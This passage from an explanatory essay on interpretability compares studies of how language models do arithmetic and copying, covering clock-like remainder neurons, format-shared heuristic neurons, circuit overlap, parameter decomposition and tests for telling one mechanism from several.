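Much of the addition takes place in the MLP block of layer 18. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons there, about 0.2% of the layer, whose output lies largely in the directions that carry the sum. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while setting all the others in the layer to zero lowered it only to 86%. Almost all the important neurons for months, weekdays and hours are among the same 28.

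These neurons work with remainders, which can be pictured as positions on a clock face. On a clock with T positions, the number n is at an angle of 2πn/T. A clock with two positions shows only whether a number is odd or even, and one with ten shows only its last digit. The 28 neurons form separate groups for clocks with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 positions. Each neuron in a group writes a vector, and the sum of these vectors points to the right place on that group's clock.

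A simplified formula shows how the clocks together pick out one number. If every clock has the same strength and the true sum is s, a candidate answer n gets the score

$$\text{score}(n) = \sum_{T} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi (n - s)}{T}\right)$$

For the sum 18 + 4 = 22, some of the candidates score as follows:

| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 50 | T = 100 | Total | Total without T = 2 |
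|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 23 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 3.06 | 4.06 |
| 24 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 3.27 | 2.27 |
| 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 3.12 | 2.12 |

Without the two-position clock, the lead of 22 over 23 shrinks from 2.9 to 0.9. When Feucht and colleagues removed just the two neurons in that clock's group, probability did move from the right answer to its neighbours. The formula may also explain why the copied sums were sometimes 100 too large. All six clock sizes divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every clock.

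This set comes much closer to being one mechanism than a list of neurons whose ablation does damage. Its members have known roles, later layers use their combined result, and four tasks share it. But the study doesn't explain how the model converts the sum into a month, and the rest of the network ran normally in the tests on layer 18. Feucht and colleagues also had to make the signals ten times stronger than usual to steer answers by changing the clocks directly, so other features probably contribute.

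### Whether the two accounts conflict

The two accounts of arithmetic conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to even sums belongs to the two-position clock and also fits the definition of a remainder heuristic. A neuron in the 100-position group responds to a broad stretch of numbers, so it could look like a range heuristic. Nikankin and colleagues regard features like these as one part of a larger mechanism.

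The studies also cover different parts of the calculation. The heuristics come from 16 layers and all four operators, while the 28 neurons come from one layer and addition alone. Layer 18 may compute the sum, and some of the later heuristic neurons may then turn it into logits for particular numbers.

The two accounts differ on how the neurons combine. In the first, the combination has no order, whereas in the second, the neurons form groups that each calculate one remainder. Researchers could test whether the accounts describe parts of the same mechanism by removing the 28 neurons and checking whether later heuristic neurons still respond to their usual patterns. If they stop, they depend on the addition in layer 18; otherwise, the model has another route to the sum. The 24% accuracy that remains without the 28 neurons could come from such a route, or from neurons that do addition but that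 the search missed.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether the same neurons work for problems written in symbols, in words or in Python code. In Llama-3-8B, the answer becomes readable from the residual stream at layer 19 in all three formats, which fits with addition happening just before that layer. When they ranked the neurons separately for each format, the three lists overlapped most at the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and less when extended further, so lower-ranked neurons tend to be more specific to a format. This resembles the shared and private components in the example with 50 prompt types.

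Naganna and colleagues next took problems that the model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, while copying those of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from different activations in a shared circuit, not from different circuits.

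That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The copied activations came from late layers of a run that had found the right answer, so they probably already contained that answer. Any method of calculation that ends in these neurons would give the same experimental result. The experiment shows that the formats share their last steps, but the earlier steps could differ.

A shared neuron doesn't necessarily play exactly the same role in each format, either. Naganna and colleagues classified the shared neurons using the heuristic patterns from the earlier study. On average across the operators, only 30.6% of the neurons matched exactly in all three formats. The figure was 53.9% for addition and between 20% and 25% for the other operators. Most neurons kept some of their roles, since the overlap between two formats averaged 0.75.

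### Different circuits, one mechanism

Two different sets of components may also implement the same mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues divided words into four bands by how common they were in the training data, then looked for the circuit that copies words from each band. They used ACDC, a method that tests connections one at a time and discards those whose removal barely changes the output. They ran it three times on each of five Pythia models for each band and for a mixed set of words as a comparison, which produced 75 circuits.

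In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared 37% of their combined connections, and two from the same band shared 39%. Most of the difference between circuits therefore comes from repeating the search, so the low overlap across bands is little evidence of separate mechanisms for common and rare words.

Each circuit also worked on the words used to find the others. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all the conditions and added those found in only one band. In the largest model, the addition raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on that band and by 73 on the other conditions, so the added connections weren't specific to the band. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered almost all of the full circuits' performance. Many connections can apparently replace one another, and tiny differences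 in the data determine which ones the search keeps.

The same tests can detect separate mechanisms when they exist. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models on a task with two rules, where the first token determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or give a memorised answer. Adding the connections specific to one rule did not help the models follow the other.

Successful transfer doesn't rule out two separate routes with different steps. If each route could handle every prompt, a circuit containing either one would work for all the bands. The paper acknowledges that its results are compatible with duplicate routes. The shared connections include the two known steps of copying, which is better evidence for a single mechanism. In the largest model, the shared part contains all 25 heads that attend to the answer in the way induction heads do.

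A single list of components can also hide different mechanisms. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced which information makes each attention head attend where it does. A head's raw attention score from position d to position s is a sum over pairs of directions:

$$\text{score}(d,s) = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_d \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_s)$$

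Here x is the residual stream at a position, and σ is the strength of each pair of directions u and v. Earlier components can raise the score by writing along any of these directions. Franco and colleagues identify which component writes along which direction and call each combination of component and direction a signal.

On the task with Alice and Bob, GPT-2 small's circuits fell into groups according to the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's circuits depended more on small differences in wording. The same heads received different signals in different groups, so they used different information to find the right name. Across four languages, the models reused many components for the task, but the signals were often specific to one language. Two prompts could therefore produce the same ranking of heads even though the steps leading to those heads differ.

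### Choosing the units

A different choice of units can also turn many small contributors into one large one. Suppose 1,000 neurons each add 0.004 to the margin, for a total of 4. No neuron stands out, and removing ten of them lowers the margin by just 0.04. But if they all write along the same direction v, with strengths aᵢ, their combined output is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{1000} a_i v = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{1000} a_i\Big) v$$

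This is a single vector, v, with one strength, and removing it as a unit takes away the whole margin of 4. It is therefore correct to say both that importance is spread evenly over the neurons and that it is concentrated entirely in the direction v.

A useful unit has to take account of what a component reads as well as what it writes. If we chose units only to minimize the count, we could always get a count of one by using the answer's own direction, because every contribution to the answer's logit acts along it. That single unit would combine thousands of arithmetic neurons and hide the fact that they respond to different patterns.

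Parameter decomposition tries to find such units in the model's weights. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, plus a small remainder. Leaving out the remainder, the matrix's output for an input x is

$$Wx = \sum_c (v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$$

Each subcomponent reads how far x points along one direction, v, and writes that amount along another, u. If the 1,000 neurons in the example all read the same direction, one subcomponent can describe their input weights and another their output weights. If they read many different directions, one subcomponent can still describe the output weights, but the input weights need many more.

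A matrix can be split up in countless ways, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* trains the subcomponents to meet four requirements:

- Together they add up to the original weights.
- As few as possible matter on any particular input.
- Those that matter reproduce the model's output whichever of the others are present.
- Each one is as simple as possible.

To enforce the middle two, a second network estimates how important each subcomponent is at each token, from 0 to 1. Training then weakens the unimportant ones by varying amounts, including combinations chosen to change the output as much as possible. If the output does change, training adjusts the estimates or the subcomponents.

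The method gave about 10,000 active subcomponents in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. On average, 205 mattered at each token. Most of the subcomponents that determine where heads attend had weights in every head of their layer. This is indirect evidence that heads share some computations. If they do, ranking heads separately would split one unit into several entries.

The decomposition is far from exact. Keeping only the subcomponents with some estimated importance raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The third requirement also holds only loosely. When researchers searched briefly for damaging combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents, the divergence from the original output was 0.83. A search 16 times as long raised it to 40. Even good units would only be candidates for parts of a mechanism,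 since researchers would still have to show how they work together.

### Tests that distinguish one mechanism from several

The simplest improvement is to measure effects on each prompt separately, which avoids the pooling problem. Rai and colleagues score the model's connections on each prompt, group prompts with similar scores, and find a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses and test them by checking whether each circuit fails on the other groups' prompts. This caution is justified because, in the copying experiments, searches on the same kind of prompt can return quite different connections. Repeating the search within a group would show how much variation to expect by chance.

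Ablating one subgroup of components at a time can show whether different kinds of prompt depend on different components. In the models trained on two rules, Bayat Makou and colleagues removed the attention heads in the last three of the four layers. This damaged copying but left the memorised answers intact, and removing the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. Six of the seven models that had learned both rules showed this pattern. General damage can't easily explain it, because that would harm both abilities. The results have to be kept separate for each kind of prompt, because an average can hide a large effect. In the example with 50 types, removing one type's private components halves the margin on its own prompts but lowers the overall average by only 1%.

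Path interventions test whether one step depends on another. The researcher changes only what a component passes to one later component, instead of removing the component completely. In the copying mechanism, the researcher would block the previous-token head's output from reaching the induction head, while every other component still receives it. If copying fails, the induction head uses the previous-token head's output.

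Testing whole components can make a proposed mechanism look more complete than it is, because connections outside the mechanism also contribute to accuracy. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept only the connections common to all their conditions, accuracy was lower than when they kept every outgoing connection of the same components. The difference ranged from 22 percentage points in the smallest model to 85 in the largest.

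A good account of a mechanism should also predict what the model does with unfamiliar inputs. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well, one requiring as many opening as closing brackets and the other also requiring proper nesting. A model's classification of a new string such as "())(", which satisfies only the first rule, shows which rule the model has learned.

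Models with attention heads that tracked nesting errors on the training data were more likely to apply the nesting rule to new strings. The heads therefore helped predict behaviour that the researchers hadn't yet observed, but this didn't establish that the heads produced it. Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to all earlier tokens, which removes any error-tracking pattern. Models with one type of error-tracking head then followed the nesting rule less, as expected. Models with another type followed it more, so those heads had been weakening the rule even though their presence predicted it.

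Ablation on familiar inputs was also a poor guide to new ones. The same intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but often had large effects on new strings, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.24. The models may have had backups that worked only on the kind of data they were trained on. Researchers therefore need to both predict the model's answers to new inputs and repeat their ablations on those inputs.
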